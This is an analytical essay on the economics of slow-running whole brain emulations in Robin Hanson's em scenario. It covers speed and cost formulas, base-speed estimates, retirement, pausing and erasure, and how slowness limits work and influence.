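# Slow Emulated Minds in an Economy of Fast Copies

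## Emulated minds, copying and running speed

A whole brain emulation is a computer model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to think and act as that person would. Nobody has built one. To make one, engineers would scan a brain's structure in very fine detail, turn the scan into software, and run it on suitable hardware with a physical or virtual body. The economist Robin Hanson calls such a mind an "em", and most of the economic writing on ems is his. Since an em is software, anyone with its data and spare hardware could copy it and run it faster or slower than a human brain, though more speed would cost more. An economy of ems would probably include minds running at very different speeds, with fast copies doing most of the work and other minds running slowly because that is cheap. Whether the slow minds would keep any work, property, influence or respect is largely an economic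 question.

The field still uses the definition of emulation from *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical roadmap from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. A simulation reproduces a system's outward results, while an emulation also reproduces the internal causes of those results, at some chosen level of detail. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model may imitate the diarist's style well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely invent an answer. An emulation would either have the memory or know that it didn't.

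Sandberg and Bostrom describe the system being emulated as a state *x* that changes step by step under a rule *f* and inputs *I*, so that *x*(*t*+1) = *f*(*I*, *x*(*t*)). An emulation applies the same rule to a matching state. Because the state at any moment is a body of data, a technician could copy it to a second machine, creating two minds with the same memories that would diverge as their experiences differed. The variable *t* counts steps rather than seconds, so the rule doesn't determine how quickly the hardware must compute them. This is why Sandberg and Bostrom let an emulation match the original's behaviour "possibly with a speed difference". Suppose each step covers a tenth of a millisecond of brain activity. Hardware that computes 10,000 steps a second then runs the mind at human speed. At 10 million steps a second the mind runs a thousand times faster, and at ten steps a second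 it runs at a thousandth of human speed.

Brains are noisy and very plausibly chaotic, so no model would track its original exactly for long. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a weaker standard: the model's errors should stay below the brain's own noise, and the em should behave as the original might have. They also hypothesize that builders would need to understand only the brain's parts and the local rules by which each part changes, not the brain as a whole. Hanson's scenario depends heavily on this hypothesis.

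### Units of speed

Subjective time is the time a mind lives through, measured by how much it thinks and experiences. Objective time is time on an outside clock. A mind's speed is its subjective time divided by objective time, so an ordinary human's speed is 1. Hanson adds metric prefixes to his word "em", so a kilo-em runs at 1,000 times human speed, a milli-em at one thousandth and a micro-em at one millionth. The entries below follow arithmetically from these definitions.

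| Mind | Speed | Lives through, in one objective year | Objective time needed for one subjective hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kilo-em | 1,000 | 1,000 years | 3.6 seconds |
| Human | 1 | 1 year | 1 hour |
| Milli-em | 1/1,000 | about 8 hours 46 minutes | about 42 days |
| Micro-em | 1/1,000,000 | about 32 seconds | about 114 years |

A kilo-em runs a million times faster than a milli-em. It experiences a thousand years in the time a milli-em experiences one long working day.

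### Hanson's scenario

The scenario goes back to *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson 1994), which calls ems by their older name, "uploads". Hanson supposes that people learn to model small pieces of the brain before they learn to write human-level intelligence from scratch. In his argument about wages, someone offers to pay for a copy of a contract lawyer who is herself an em. She might well agree if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living, which she might think if its wages, plus interest on any starting wealth, cover some minimum standard. If lawyers earn well above that minimum, the copy could even borrow the price of its own hardware and repay the loan out of earnings. So she keeps agreeing to copies, each of which adds to the supply of lawyers, and wages fall to the lowest income at which she would still make another.

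Wages would fall even if most ems refused to copy themselves for low wages. A few willing ems would be enough, provided that they could not conspire to hold wages up, and a large fraction of all contract lawyers would end up as copies of a single person. Hanson adds that selection would then favor ems whose values let them accept copying at low wages, and these ems would soon make up most of the population. The argument's weak point is its assumption that ems are free to copy themselves. Hanson grants in his later book that strong global coordination could prevent the fall in wages, though he thinks it would require surveillance on a scale that is hard to manage.

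*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) sets out the scenario in full. Hanson assumes that emulations ("ems") are cheap to make and uses standard results from economics, physics and other fields to work out what follows, usually with competitive markets and little regulation. He also assumes that nobody can usefully redesign an em's mind beyond a limited set of tweaks. By the time 1,000 people have been scanned and 1,000 useful tweaks exist, he expects almost all wages to be within about a factor of four of the cost of renting an em's hardware and utilities. In this scenario, short-lived copies called "spurs" do most of the work, each completing one task and then ending or retiring.

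The typical working em in this economy is a kilo-em, which runs a thousand times faster than a human. The first ems would have little reason to run that fast. As the 1994 paper points out, most of their colleagues would be ordinary humans and most machinery would be tuned to human reactions, so extra speed would often not be worth the cost of the extra hardware. A faster common speed becomes worthwhile once ems deal mainly with other ems. Ordinary humans then become slow minds without having changed, as far behind a kilo-em as a milli-em is behind a human. In MIT IDE's interview *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, Hanson expects all humans to retire quickly, though as a group they would be rich and getting richer.

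Hanson expects the em economy to double every few weeks, mainly because factories could make workers as quickly as they make other capital. Fast thinking contributes little in his account. He bases the estimate on how long today's factories would need to duplicate their own mass and on how growth accelerated between the foraging, farming and industrial eras. Three eras are a very small sample, so the estimate is probably best read as "much faster than now". If the economy doubled every month, a kilo-em would experience about 83 years between doublings, and a milli-em about 44 minutes. Hanson's rough guess is that the whole era would last a year or two of objective time, which a micro-em would experience as about a minute at most.

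Ems do not age physically, but Hanson thinks that minds grow inflexible with experience, so that within a few subjective centuries an em can no longer compete with younger ones. It can then retire very cheaply by running slowly, since most of the cost of running a mind depends on its speed. These retirees, along with humans, are the main slow minds in his scenario.

### Four senses of "marginalised"

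In the 1994 paper, Hanson tells readers who would not want to be copied to get used to leaving "a rich but marginalized lineage". The phrase sounds odd because people tend not to distinguish between several kinds of exclusion. A group is marginalised if it has little share in one or more of four things: work, wealth, say over decisions, and social regard. It can lack some of these and still have others. A wealthy pensioner today has no work but often has property, a vote and the respect of the neighbours, while a badly paid migrant worker may have work but none of the other three.

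The difference between a share and an absolute amount also matters, most of all for wealth. Hanson's uncopied family gets richer in absolute terms but owns a declining fraction of the total. For illustration, if the economy doubled every month for a year, it would grow by a factor of 4,096. A family whose fortune grew tenfold in that year would have done very well by historical standards, but its share of the world's wealth would have fallen to about a four-hundredth of what it was.

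### The state of brain emulation

Almost everything written about slow ems is reasoning from assumptions. Researchers can check parts of it against hardware figures and human precedents, and there are a few surveys of opinion. But there is no em labour market to observe, and work on brain emulation is still at the level of the fruit fly.

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. Researchers have complete wiring diagrams, called connectomes, for the roundworm *C. elegans* and the adult fruit fly. The largest densely reconstructed piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex. In humans it is about a cubic millimetre of temporal cortex, where researchers have fully proofread only 104 of roughly 16,000 identified cells. Recording a working brain is harder still, and no team has recorded more than 90 per cent of any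 animal's neurons individually and at the same time. Such recordings matter because wiring alone does not determine how strongly one neuron drives another. The cost of mapping has fallen from an estimated $16,500 per neuron for the original worm connectome to about $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish, but images of a whole human brain at synaptic resolution would still fill at least two zettabytes (two billion terabytes). Zanichelli and colleagues also find that memory and the links between chips are now the main hardware limits for mammal-sized models, and that raw processing power is a lesser problem. Running an emulated mind more slowly reduces the processing power it needs but not the memory.

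In March 2026 a startup, Eon Systems, claimed to have emulated a fruit fly's full brain. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the company connected a model of over 125,000 fly neurons to a virtual body, which then showed several behaviours, and it plans to emulate a mouse brain of 70 million neurons within two years. The brain model is based on one that Philip Shiu and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024. According to *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, that model's wiring and the number of contacts between cells come from the fly, but its thresholds and time constants are the same for every neuron because nobody can measure them cell by cell. When the modellers switch on the sugar-sensing neurons, activity does reach the motor neuron that extends the fly's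 proboscis. Experimenters also tested the model's predictions by activating the predicted cells in living flies, and found that some predictions held and some failed.

The model therefore has real scientific content, but it falls well short of a copied fly. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) writes that "we have not uploaded flies". He was responding to a wave of online demonstrations that followed the release of a newer map, MaleCNS, which covers about 166,700 neurons according to Popular AI (2026), in *Fruit fly brain AI is real*. The new map includes the nerve cord that carries motor signals to the body, and Mineault thinks this could change a great deal for simulation. But most of the demonstrations whose code he could find did not run the full loop from sensation to movement, and in several of them a separately trained controller produced the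 behaviour and the fly's wiring was irrelevant.

### Whether ems would come first

Hanson's scenario requires ems to arrive while other software is still poor at most human jobs. *The Age of Em* assumes that other artificial intelligence will be less than halfway to human level at that point. Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 specialists in February and March 2025 for *Futures with Digital Minds*, and few of them thought that order likely. The participants included researchers on digital minds, AI researchers and policy experts, philosophers and a few professional forecasters. The survey defined a "digital mind" as any computer system capable of subjective experience, with a capacity for welfare at least roughly as high as a human's, so the term covered both ems and AI systems.

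Participants divided 100 per cent between possibilities for the first digital minds. The median was 50 per cent for machine-learning systems, 15 for brain simulations, 10 for other designs and 20 for there never being any digital minds. Yet the same participants thought brain simulations were the most likely to be capable of experience in principle, with a median of 88 per cent against 70 for machine learning. They thought machine learning was more likely to come first because such systems already exist and attract the funding, whereas large brain-simulation projects have often missed their goals.

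Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who take digital minds seriously. A bigger problem is that they asked about consciousness, while Hanson's economics only requires ems that can do a job. The survey still bears indirectly on his view that ems will arrive before artificial general intelligence (AGI). In it, 89 per cent of respondents judged digital minds unlikely to arrive before AGI, which implies that ems are unlikely to come first if they would be conscious. Caviola and Saad caution that this answer may partly reflect confidence that AGI is close.

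In *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, a later post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson answers that ems could compete even after a great deal of AI progress. He argues that human workers lose ground to computers partly because brains run on biological hardware that hardly improves. Ems would run on the same hardware as their rivals, so they would win back many tasks that humans had lost. Mental work is also so varied that he expects no single kind of software to be best at all of it soon, unless one team suddenly finds the key to general intelligence, which he considers very unlikely. He thinks the book would remain a fair guide even if ems earned only 10 per cent of world income. In the book, he gave it at least a 5 per cent chance of being usefully informative; in the post, he raises this to 80 per cent. This is his estimate of his own work, and the bet he offers doesn't specify what share of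 income ems must earn or by when. He presented the scenario again in *The Age of EM*, a talk for the Foresight Institute (Hanson, 2026).

The disagreement is over whether a copied human brain would still beat the software of the day at any paid tasks. Equal hardware does not guarantee that it would. If AI systems can already do everything an em can on less hardware, the em's wage falls below the cost of running it and the large em workforce never forms. Emulation has reached the fruit fly, while machine learning is already in wide commercial use, so AI looks clearly more likely to come first. The fast majority might then be AI systems, with ems a minority if they arrive at all.

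Much of Hanson's reasoning about speed would also apply to AI systems, because they too are software that their owners can copy and run faster on more hardware. This includes his points about the price of speed and the delay in waiting for a slow partner to reply. His reasoning about attitudes applies less well to them. A kilo-em is a copy of a human being, with human feelings about elders and promises, and it can expect to be a slow retiree itself one day, whereas an AI system need not have those feelings or that expectation.

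## What it costs to run a mind slowly, and who would do it

An em needs processors to compute the next state of its brain and memory to hold the current one. In *Time flies when robots rule the earth* (2015), Katja Grace of the research project AI Impacts explains how speed affects the cost of each, using reasoning she credits to Hanson. If Anna runs twice as fast as Ben, she needs about twice as much computing power, which costs about twice as much, but she needs about the same amount of memory. If Ben halves his speed, his computing bill halves but his memory bill stays the same.

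A short formula captures this. Let *s* be an em's speed, with a human at 1. Let *k* be the cost of the computing that would run the em at human speed for one objective year, including energy and cooling. Let *b* be the cost of storing the em for that year, as a fraction of *k*. The total cost per objective year is then

*C*(*s*) = *k*(*s* + *b*)

Of the total cost, *k*(*s* + *b*), computing accounts for *ks* and storage for *kb*. The two are equal when the speed *s* equals *b*, which Hanson calls the base speed. Dividing the total by *s* gives a cost per subjective year of *k*(1 + *b*/*s*).

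| Speed | Cost per objective year | Cost per subjective year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times base speed | 1,001*kb* | 1.001*k* |
| 10 times base speed | 11*kb* | 1.1*k* |
| Base speed | 2*kb* | 2*k* |
| A tenth of base speed | 1.1*kb* | 11*k* |
| Paused | *kb* | (no subjective time) |

Well above base speed, a subjective year costs about *k* however fast the em lives through it, so slowing down only spreads the same cost over more objective time. A kilo-em lives a subjective year in under nine hours and a milli-em takes a thousand years, but both pay about the same for it. Below base speed, slowing down cuts an em's subjective time by a larger proportion than its costs. An em that drops from base speed to a tenth of it loses 90 per cent of its subjective time and saves 45 per cent of its costs.

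An em would probably also want a backup and protection against data theft. If it has to pay for these by the objective year, whatever its speed, they raise *b*, as storage does.

### How far cost stays proportional to speed

The formula assumes that computing cost is proportional to speed, which should hold because brains are highly parallel. Billions of neurons work at once, each slowly by the standards of electronics. On slow em hardware, one processor can compute many neurons in turn. Adding a second processor and giving each half the neurons doubles the speed and roughly doubles the cost. This stops working once the work can't be divided much further, and after that more speed requires faster circuits.

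In *Scales*, a chapter of *The Age of Em*, Hanson makes two rough estimates of the "top cheap" speed, the highest speed at which an em's cost is still nearly proportional to its speed. The first compares signals in human nerve fibres, which travel at 0.5 to 120 metres per second, with signals on circuit boards, which travel at about half the speed of light, or between one million and 300 million times faster. The second compares reaction times. A real neuron usually takes at least 20 milliseconds to react, and the fastest circuits switch about 10 billion times faster. If a program needed 10,000 of these circuit cycles to work out whether a neuron fires, the em would run about a million times faster than a human. Hanson thinks 10,000 cycles is enough for quite a complex program, but the limit would be lower if energy and cooling made the fastest circuits unprofitable to run.

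His estimates of the proportional range vary. In a 2012 talk, *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, he put it at up to ten million times human speed. In a post on Overcoming Bias, he suggests perhaps a million. Above that, he writes, each further 1 per cent of speed adds more than 1 per cent to the cost, and this premium grows without limit as the em approaches a maximum of perhaps a billion times human speed.

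There are reasons to expect some loss even inside the proportional range. Chips generally use more energy per operation when they run faster, and splitting a brain over more processors means more messages between them. The best recent evidence on the second problem comes from *CerebroSim* (2026), which describes a simulation with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, roughly the size of a human brain, on a supercomputer with 18,432 nodes. Adding nodes to a brain of fixed size produced 94 per cent of the speed-up that strict proportionality would predict. This suggests that communication between processors doesn't ruin proportionality straight away. However, the simulation does not emulate an actual person, and its test covered a factor of at most 18,432, while Hanson needs a factor of a million or more.

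Slow minds should have less trouble here, because a processor can divide its time among many of them. They need to know the bottom of the range, which depends on *b*.

### Estimating the base speed

Hanson asked Grace for figures on the brain's memory and computing while finishing the book in 2015. According to her post, the slowest ems would run at between 10⁻¹⁴ and 10⁻⁶ of human speed, with a middle estimate of 10⁻¹⁰, or one ten-billionth. Grace writes that immortality at these rates "looks a lot like dying." At the middle estimate, an em that had been running since the beginning of the universe would have experienced about a year.

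The method is to divide the price of storing a brain by the price of running one. AI Impacts' *Costs of human-level hardware* gives both prices, in 2015 dollars and for hardware that lasts five years. Storage costs $0.007 to $0.07 an hour, and computing costs from $2 an hour to $700 billion an hour when hardware is measured by arithmetic operations per second (FLOPS). Dividing the lowest storage price by the highest computing price gives 10⁻¹⁴, which matches the published lower end. But dividing the highest storage price by the lowest computing price gives about 1/30, some 35,000 times the published upper end of 10⁻⁶. The middle estimate is the geometric midpoint of the published range, so correcting the upper end would change it too.

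A second measure of computing, which may suit brains better, is how quickly hardware passes information between connected points. By this measure, AI Impacts estimates that running a brain at human speed costs $4,700 to $170,000 an hour. Its *Cost of human-level information storage* divides the cost of storage by these figures and gets a ratio between a twenty-millionth and a seventy-thousandth. Even the low end is at least 500 times the middle estimate.

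Estimates of the computing price vary hugely because people disagree about how much detail an emulation needs. In an earlier post, Grace (2015) collected figures from about 3 × 10¹³ operations per second, based on an estimate by the roboticist Hans Moravec, to 10²⁵, Sandberg and Bostrom's figure for a model that includes the cell's chemistry. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) reports that published figures span 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ because the question "how much computation does a brain do?" has no canonical answer. It uses 10¹⁶ as a convenient unit, but says this much computing would not necessarily reproduce a human mind.

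The storage figure looks firmer, but it is probably too low. AI Impacts (2015) took 10 to 100 terabytes as the common view among neuroscientists, based on the simple assumption that each synapse stores about one byte. At one byte per synapse, its own synapse count would give 180 to 320 terabytes. A Salk Institute estimate, reported by Scientific American in *New Estimate Boosts the Human Brain's Memory Capacity 10-Fold*, is about 1,000 terabytes. *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (2025) also gives roughly 1,000 terabytes, for connection strengths alone. An emulation must also record each synapse's location and type. The essay *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* allows about 100 bits per synapse for all this, or roughly 2,000 terabytes in total.

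The lowest base speeds in the range are probably not achievable. The bottom figure, 10⁻¹⁴, combines the most detailed model of the brain, which includes its chemistry, with the smallest estimate of its memory, one byte per synapse. A model that tracks the chemistry of every cell would have to store that chemistry too, which would take far more memory.

An illustrative calculation with better-matched inputs gives a much higher base speed. Storing 1,000 terabytes at AI Impacts' price of $30 per terabyte costs $30,000, or about 70 cents an hour over five years. Grace estimates that the computing for a model of spiking neurons (10¹⁸ operations per second) costs about $100,000 an hour. Dividing the storage cost by the computing cost gives a base speed of about seven millionths of human speed. With 10¹⁶ operations per second, at $1,000 an hour, the base speed is about 1/1,500 of human speed.

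These differences affect how much slow minds would save. In the *Introduction* to *The Age of Em*, cost is proportional to speed down to at least a millionth of human speed. If the base speed is seven millionths, a micro-em pays eight times as much per subjective year as a human-speed em. If it is 1/1,500, even a milli-em pays about 1.7 times as much. If it is 1/30, the least favourable figure that AI Impacts' prices allow, an em that retired from human speed to a thousandth of it would cut its costs only about 30-fold.

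The formula also treats all memory as the same, though AI Impacts priced the cheap, slow kind, such as disks. An em running at human speed would need much of its brain state in working memory, which costs far more per byte, while a very slow em could use disks. Slowing down might therefore save more than the formula implies over the part of the speed range where the em moves to cheaper memory. *CerebroSim* reduces its memory needs by regenerating some data when needed instead of storing it. This would probably help an em less, since its memories are held in particular connections that no general rule could regenerate.

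It is also unclear whether a ratio based on 2015 prices is a good guide to the prices ems would face. In the Overcoming Bias post *The Ghosts Of Em*, Hanson says the ratio has apparently changed little over four decades, which gives him some hope that it will last. AI Impacts finds that the price of computing falls tenfold about every four years and the price of storage about every 4.6 years. If both rates held for forty years, the base speed would rise by a factor of about 20. That increase is small compared with the other uncertainties, but AI Impacts also notes that storage prices hardly fell between 2011 and 2015.

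Two of the published results also contain arithmetic errors. Hanson writes that em speeds over which cost is proportional to speed may span a factor of "a billion trillion" (10²¹), but a range from 10⁻¹⁴ to a million times human speed spans a factor of 10²⁰. Grace writes that an em running at the highest estimate since the beginning of the universe would have experienced a thousand years. The universe is about 13.8 billion years old, so at a millionth of human speed the em would have experienced nearly 14,000 years. Neither error changes the argument. The base speed is best treated as uncertain by many orders of magnitude, and more likely to be above the middle estimate than below it.

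### Who would run slowly

Retirees, the ems too inflexible to compete, are the largest group in Hanson's scenario. In the 2012 talk, he describes whole teams retiring together and running at about a thousandth of their working speed. Because they all slow down together, friends can still talk normally. The outside world appears to them to speed up, and they get to see what happens in the future.

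Running slowly is very cheap for an em with a long career behind it. Suppose a kilo-em works for a subjective century, which takes about 36 objective days, and saves an amount equal to 1 per cent of its computing costs. Ignoring interest and storage, the savings would pay for a thousand objective years as a milli-em, far longer than Hanson expects the em era to last.

By contrast, a spur that works for one subjective hour uses one hour's worth of computing, but a year of retirement as a milli-em uses nearly nine. Suppose that a kilo-em makes one spur every subjective day and that every spur retires to a thousandth of human speed. After one objective year there are 365,000 retired spurs, and running them costs more than a third as much as running the worker. Since Hanson expects most ems at any time to be spurs, and wages to be close to the cost of hardware, few employers would want to pay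 for this. He writes that a spur will end, "or perhaps retire to a far slower speed". Retirement at a millionth of human speed would be far cheaper, if the base speed is low enough to allow it. The number of slow minds would depend largely on what happens to spurs.

Other ems would slow down because they had lost their income. An em that can spend *y* per objective year can afford a speed of *y*/*k* − *b*, so if *y* halves, its speed roughly halves too. A kilo-em that lost 99 per cent of its income could still run at ten times human speed, and it would have to lose 99.9999 per cent to become a milli-em. But wages that barely cover hardware leave little to save, so an em that loses its job could soon have to run much slower. In *The Ghosts Of Em*, Hanson describes "a very long hill to slide down", with erasure at the bottom. By the formula, that happens when the em can no longer pay its storage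 bill, *kb*, and nobody else will.

Some minds might slow down to wait for a later era or for cheaper computing. Grace notes that at the estimated base speeds, an em would jump almost immediately into whatever follows the em economy. This is true at the middle estimate, where a thousand objective years would feel like about three seconds, but at the upper estimate they would feel like almost nine hours. If computing kept getting ten times cheaper every four years, savings that buy one subjective year today would buy ten after a four-year wait, minus a small sum for storage. This is the only case in which slowness increases how much life an em can afford, and it depends on the em's savings and storage surviving the wait.

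A few ems would run slowly because they have no use for speed. Hanson's example is an em that manages a supertanker, which responds so sluggishly that a fast mind would spend most of its time waiting. Ems that deal mainly with ordinary humans would run near human speed, which is slow by the standards of kilo-ems. He also suggests that if employers wanted more workers of one gender than the other, couples could adjust by having the partner in less demand run more slowly and speed up temporarily for their meetings. Ordinary humans would also be slow, and they are the only slow minds that cannot choose their speed.

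It is sometimes hard to tell whether a mind chose to run slowly or was forced to. A useful test is whether it would still run slowly if hardware were free. The tanker's pilot probably would, and so would an em that mainly wants to see the distant future, but an em that has run out of money would not. Retirees are harder to classify. Someone who has had enough of work might enjoy watching centuries go by, but many retirees would presumably prefer to live at their old speed, and chose slow retirement only because the alternative was to end. Spurs are also hard to classify, because each remembers agreeing to its task before it knew which copy it would be.

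The case for calling slow minds an underclass would be much stronger if most were former workers who could no longer pay for speed, because their slowness would be a form of poverty. If most were instead contented retirees and people waiting for a later era, the gap in speed would be no more sinister than the gap in working hours between pensioners and their children. Nobody has estimated the proportions, but Hanson's assumptions of low wages and forced retirement suggest that a large share of slow minds would be slow involuntarily, at least by the free-hardware test.

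### Slow running, pausing and erasure

An em could save more by not running at all. Pausing costs *kb*, half the cost of running at base speed, and a paused em can resume later without having noticed the gap. At the lowest speeds, running is hardly different from pausing. Even if Hanson's era lasted two years, an em at the middle estimate of base speed would experience about six milliseconds of it, less time than a neuron needs to react. Any argument for running slowly instead of pausing therefore has to apply to much faster minds, such as milli-ems, which would experience about seventeen and a half hours over the same two years.

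One such argument is that a milli-em still has a limited life, in which it can follow events, talk to other retirees and change its mind about what to do with its savings. A paused em relies on somebody else to wake it, and cannot notice if that person forgets or steals from it. The milli-em's advantage is modest, since a subjective minute of thought takes it about 17 objective hours.

Slow retirement may also make ems more willing to be copied. Hanson says in the talk that frequent endings might be stressful for ems, and that slow retirement is a convenient substitute. Holden Karnofsky's *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal (Final Section)*, on Cold Takes, similarly describes temporary copies that finish a task and then retire to a pleasant virtual life, run slowly and cheaply. He thinks this could make some people comfortable with copying themselves for short jobs. A promise of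 storage might reassure them less, because a copy that nobody ever restarts has, from its own point of view, ended. Employers might therefore pay for slow retirement to get willing workers, even though pausing the copies would be cheaper.

The strongest alternative to running slowly is probably to stay paused for most of the year and run at human speed for 8 hours and 46 minutes. An em that did this would get the same subjective time as a milli-em, for about the same computing, and could spend that time in ordinary conversation with humans. Hanson warns that moving a mind between different kinds of hardware could have substantial switching costs, which would favour a few long waking periods over many short ones. An em would probably prefer pausing if it valued company, and running slowly if it wanted to watch the world continuously.

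Erasing a mind is cheaper than keeping it, even at a very slow speed. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020), Shulman and Bostrom argue that economic pressures could push towards very frequent erasure of "obsolete" minds, since newer ones would generate more value with the same hardware. Running the old minds slowly removes much of this pressure, because a slow mind keeps its memory but frees nearly all of its processing power for its replacement. Even if the base speed were 1/30 of human speed, the budget of one kilo-em would pay for about 15,000 retirees at that speed, and at a base speed of seven millionths it would pay for about 70 million.

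The pressure returns when there are enough copies. The kilo-em that makes a spur every subjective day makes 365,000 in an objective year. If the base speed is seven millionths of human speed, storing them all costs about a quarter of 1 per cent of what the worker costs to run. If it is 1/30, storing them costs twelve times as much as running the worker. So the base speed may decide whether an em economy could afford to keep everyone it creates. Hanson implicitly assumes a low base speed when he writes that ems could afford to save an archive copy of themselves at least every five subjective minutes. Keeping one such copy for an objective year costs less than the five minutes of thinking only if the base speed is below about a hundred-thousandth of human speed.

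## How low speed limits work and influence

A slow mind costs little to run because it does little thinking. How much work it could still do depends partly on whether many slow minds can replace a few fast ones. The relevant measure is throughput, the total thinking that a mind and all its copies do per unit of objective time. For *N* copies that each run at speed *s*, throughput is *N* × *s*.

Computing costs are roughly proportional to speed, so a given budget buys about the same throughput whether it runs a few fast ems or many slow ones. The table shows three ways to spend the money that would buy one kilo-em's computing for an objective year.

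| Minds | Speed of each | Total thinking in the year | Time each mind lives through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 subjective years | 1,000 years |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 subjective years | 1 year |
| 1,000,000 | 1/1,000 | 1,000 subjective years | about 8 hours 46 minutes |

The slower options cost somewhat more because every mind needs its own memory. If the base speed is seven millionths of human speed, the million milli-ems cost 0.7 per cent more than the kilo-em, and if it is 1/1,500 of human speed, they cost two-thirds more. An employer who cared only about throughput might accept the 0.7 per cent premium. Most employers would also care about when the work is finished, and finishing times differ enormously among the three options.

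### Work that has to happen in order

Some steps of a task can't start until others have finished. The longest chain of such steps is called the critical path, and extra workers can't shorten it. *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (Sandberg, 2018), a paper on the effects of ever faster computing, contrasts two kinds of calculation. Adding up a list of numbers has a short critical path, since many workers can each add a pair, then add the results in pairs until one total remains. A million numbers would need only 20 rounds. Working out how three bodies move under one another's gravity has a long critical path, because each position depends on the one before.

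Suppose a design needs 1,000 hours of thought, of which 100 must happen in sequence. A kilo-em finishes it in one objective hour. A thousand human-speed ems need just over four days. A million milli-ems finish the 900 divisible hours in under an objective hour, but the other 100 take them more than 11 years. Doubling their number would save less than half an hour.

The kilo-em also remembers the whole design when it finishes, while each milli-em has seen only a tiny part and must learn the rest from the others. Copying a trained em spreads its existing skills immediately, but experience gained after copying stays with the copy that had it, and no milli-em gains more than about a day's worth in a year.

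Some work, such as checking a million unrelated contracts, can be divided almost perfectly among many workers. Milli-ems are still at a disadvantage here, because an hour's work from one of them arrives 42 days after the order. If the economy doubles every month and investments grow at the same rate, a customer would pay only about 39 per cent as much for that hour as for the same work delivered immediately. The hardware costs the same either way, so a milli-em doing such work would probably not cover its costs.

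### The demand for speed

Hanson explains an em's speed by supply and demand, and three of the seven influences he lists on demand tie that speed to the em's surroundings. Body parts have natural periods of movement, and an em gains little by reacting much faster than those periods. Smaller bodies move faster, and Hanson matches a kilo-em with a body about a millimetre tall. Ems who often talk to each other gain from running at similar speeds, so he expects speeds to clump, with each common speed about eight times the next slower one. Faster ems also notice shorter signal delays, so kilo-ems can talk naturally only within about 15 kilometres of each other.

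The other four influences mostly push speeds up. A firm would want fast ems on any project that might otherwise take much of the economy's doubling time, or that has to beat a rival's. In a negotiation or an argument, a faster em can out-think the other side. When two tasks must be closely coordinated, one em at double speed can do both without meetings, though it will probably be less skilled at each and will lose time switching between them. An em can also sleep and relax at high speed, so it spends less time away from work.

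Several of these reasons apply to managers, and Hanson expects them to be among the fastest ems. He thinks a large organisation would be tempted to give its top thousand or more management roles to a single very fast em, and to have one fast em write all of a large, intricate program. The managing em would tend to be rich and could own much of the firm, which would reduce conflicts between owners and managers. He also thinks strong central rulers would be more feasible among ems than among humans, partly because a ruler could run faster than everyone else.

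The most extreme version of the fast boss conflicts with some of Hanson's other estimates. To do a thousand jobs in a firm of kilo-ems, the boss would have to run at about a million times human speed, which is roughly where he expects speed to start costing disproportionately more. The boss would wait at least 100 subjective seconds for an answer from a subordinate 15 kilometres away, even if the signals travelled at the speed of light. The few subjective centuries after which Hanson expects minds to become uncompetitive would pass in a few hours. The firm could then start a younger copy, but that copy would not remember what its predecessor had been coordinating, so the firm would lose the benefit of keeping it all in one mind.

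A boss running eight times as fast as its subordinates would avoid most of these problems. For every hour they worked, it could give each of eight people a subjective hour of attention. This milder version seems quite plausible and is enough to put slow minds at a disadvantage. If firms choose leaders partly for being faster than their staff, an em slower than the staff has little chance of leading them.

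### Why any em would accept slowness

A commenter on a forum asked Hanson why any em without physical work to do would run below the maximum speed if speed is so cheap. One of Hanson's examples was a firm with 256 workers and 64 line managers at the same speed and a chief executive running 21 times faster. The commenter suggested replacing them with 16 workers, four managers and the chief executive, all running at 16 times the workers' original speed. This firm would do the same work in the same time with about a fifteenth as many brains to store.

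Hanson replied that faster ems must be closer together to talk naturally, so they need more expensive space and would want no more speed than their tasks require. The commenter objected that a fast em in a cheap district would still have perhaps millions of others within reach, and could slow down for the occasional distant conversation. The commenter added that a slow em pays as much for storage as a fast one but does less work, gains experience more slowly and becomes less competitive. Hanson answered that each task involves talking to particular people, and that most tasks need doing at a particular time, with little reward for doing them much sooner.

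The commenter's point about storage is probably weaker. Even if the base speed were as high as 1/30 of human speed and the workers ran only at human speed, storing all 321 brains would add about 3 per cent to the firm's computing bill. The point about experience is harder to answer, because an em that learns sixteen times faster would soon be the better worker.

Hanson's last answer explains why firms might not pay for the greatest possible speed. If colleagues need a report on Tuesday, having it on Monday is worth little more, but having it a month late may be worth nothing, and colleagues who are kilo-ems would set deadlines to suit themselves. His answers therefore support working at a thousand times human speed when a million is possible, but not at a thousandth of human speed. He seems to agree, since he expects working ems in general to be faster than milli-ems. An em running at milli-em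 speed or slower would usually have left the workforce already.

### One hour of a milli-em's thought

While a milli-em thinks for one hour, about 42 days pass. In that time, an economy that doubles every month grows about 2.6 times, and a kilo-em experiences 114 years.

News is out of date before a milli-em finishes hearing it. A five-minute bulletin takes three and a half days to play at a milli-em's speed. By then, a kilo-em that was present at the events would remember them as nearly ten years old. Hanson notes that fast ems would hear news and react to it first, and the gap is so large that a milli-em could usually learn only how things had turned out.

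Slow ems would also have trouble keeping their skills current. A milli-em would need almost 23 years to complete a 200-hour training course, but Hanson expects the whole em era to last only a year or two. Even ems much faster than humans would struggle to keep up with changing jobs. The economy would only slightly more than double during a kilo-em's subjective century of work. An em at a tenth of that speed would need a year for the same career, and the economy would grow about 4,000-fold in that time. Hanson therefore expects ems slower than kilo-ems to see their jobs change before their careers end.

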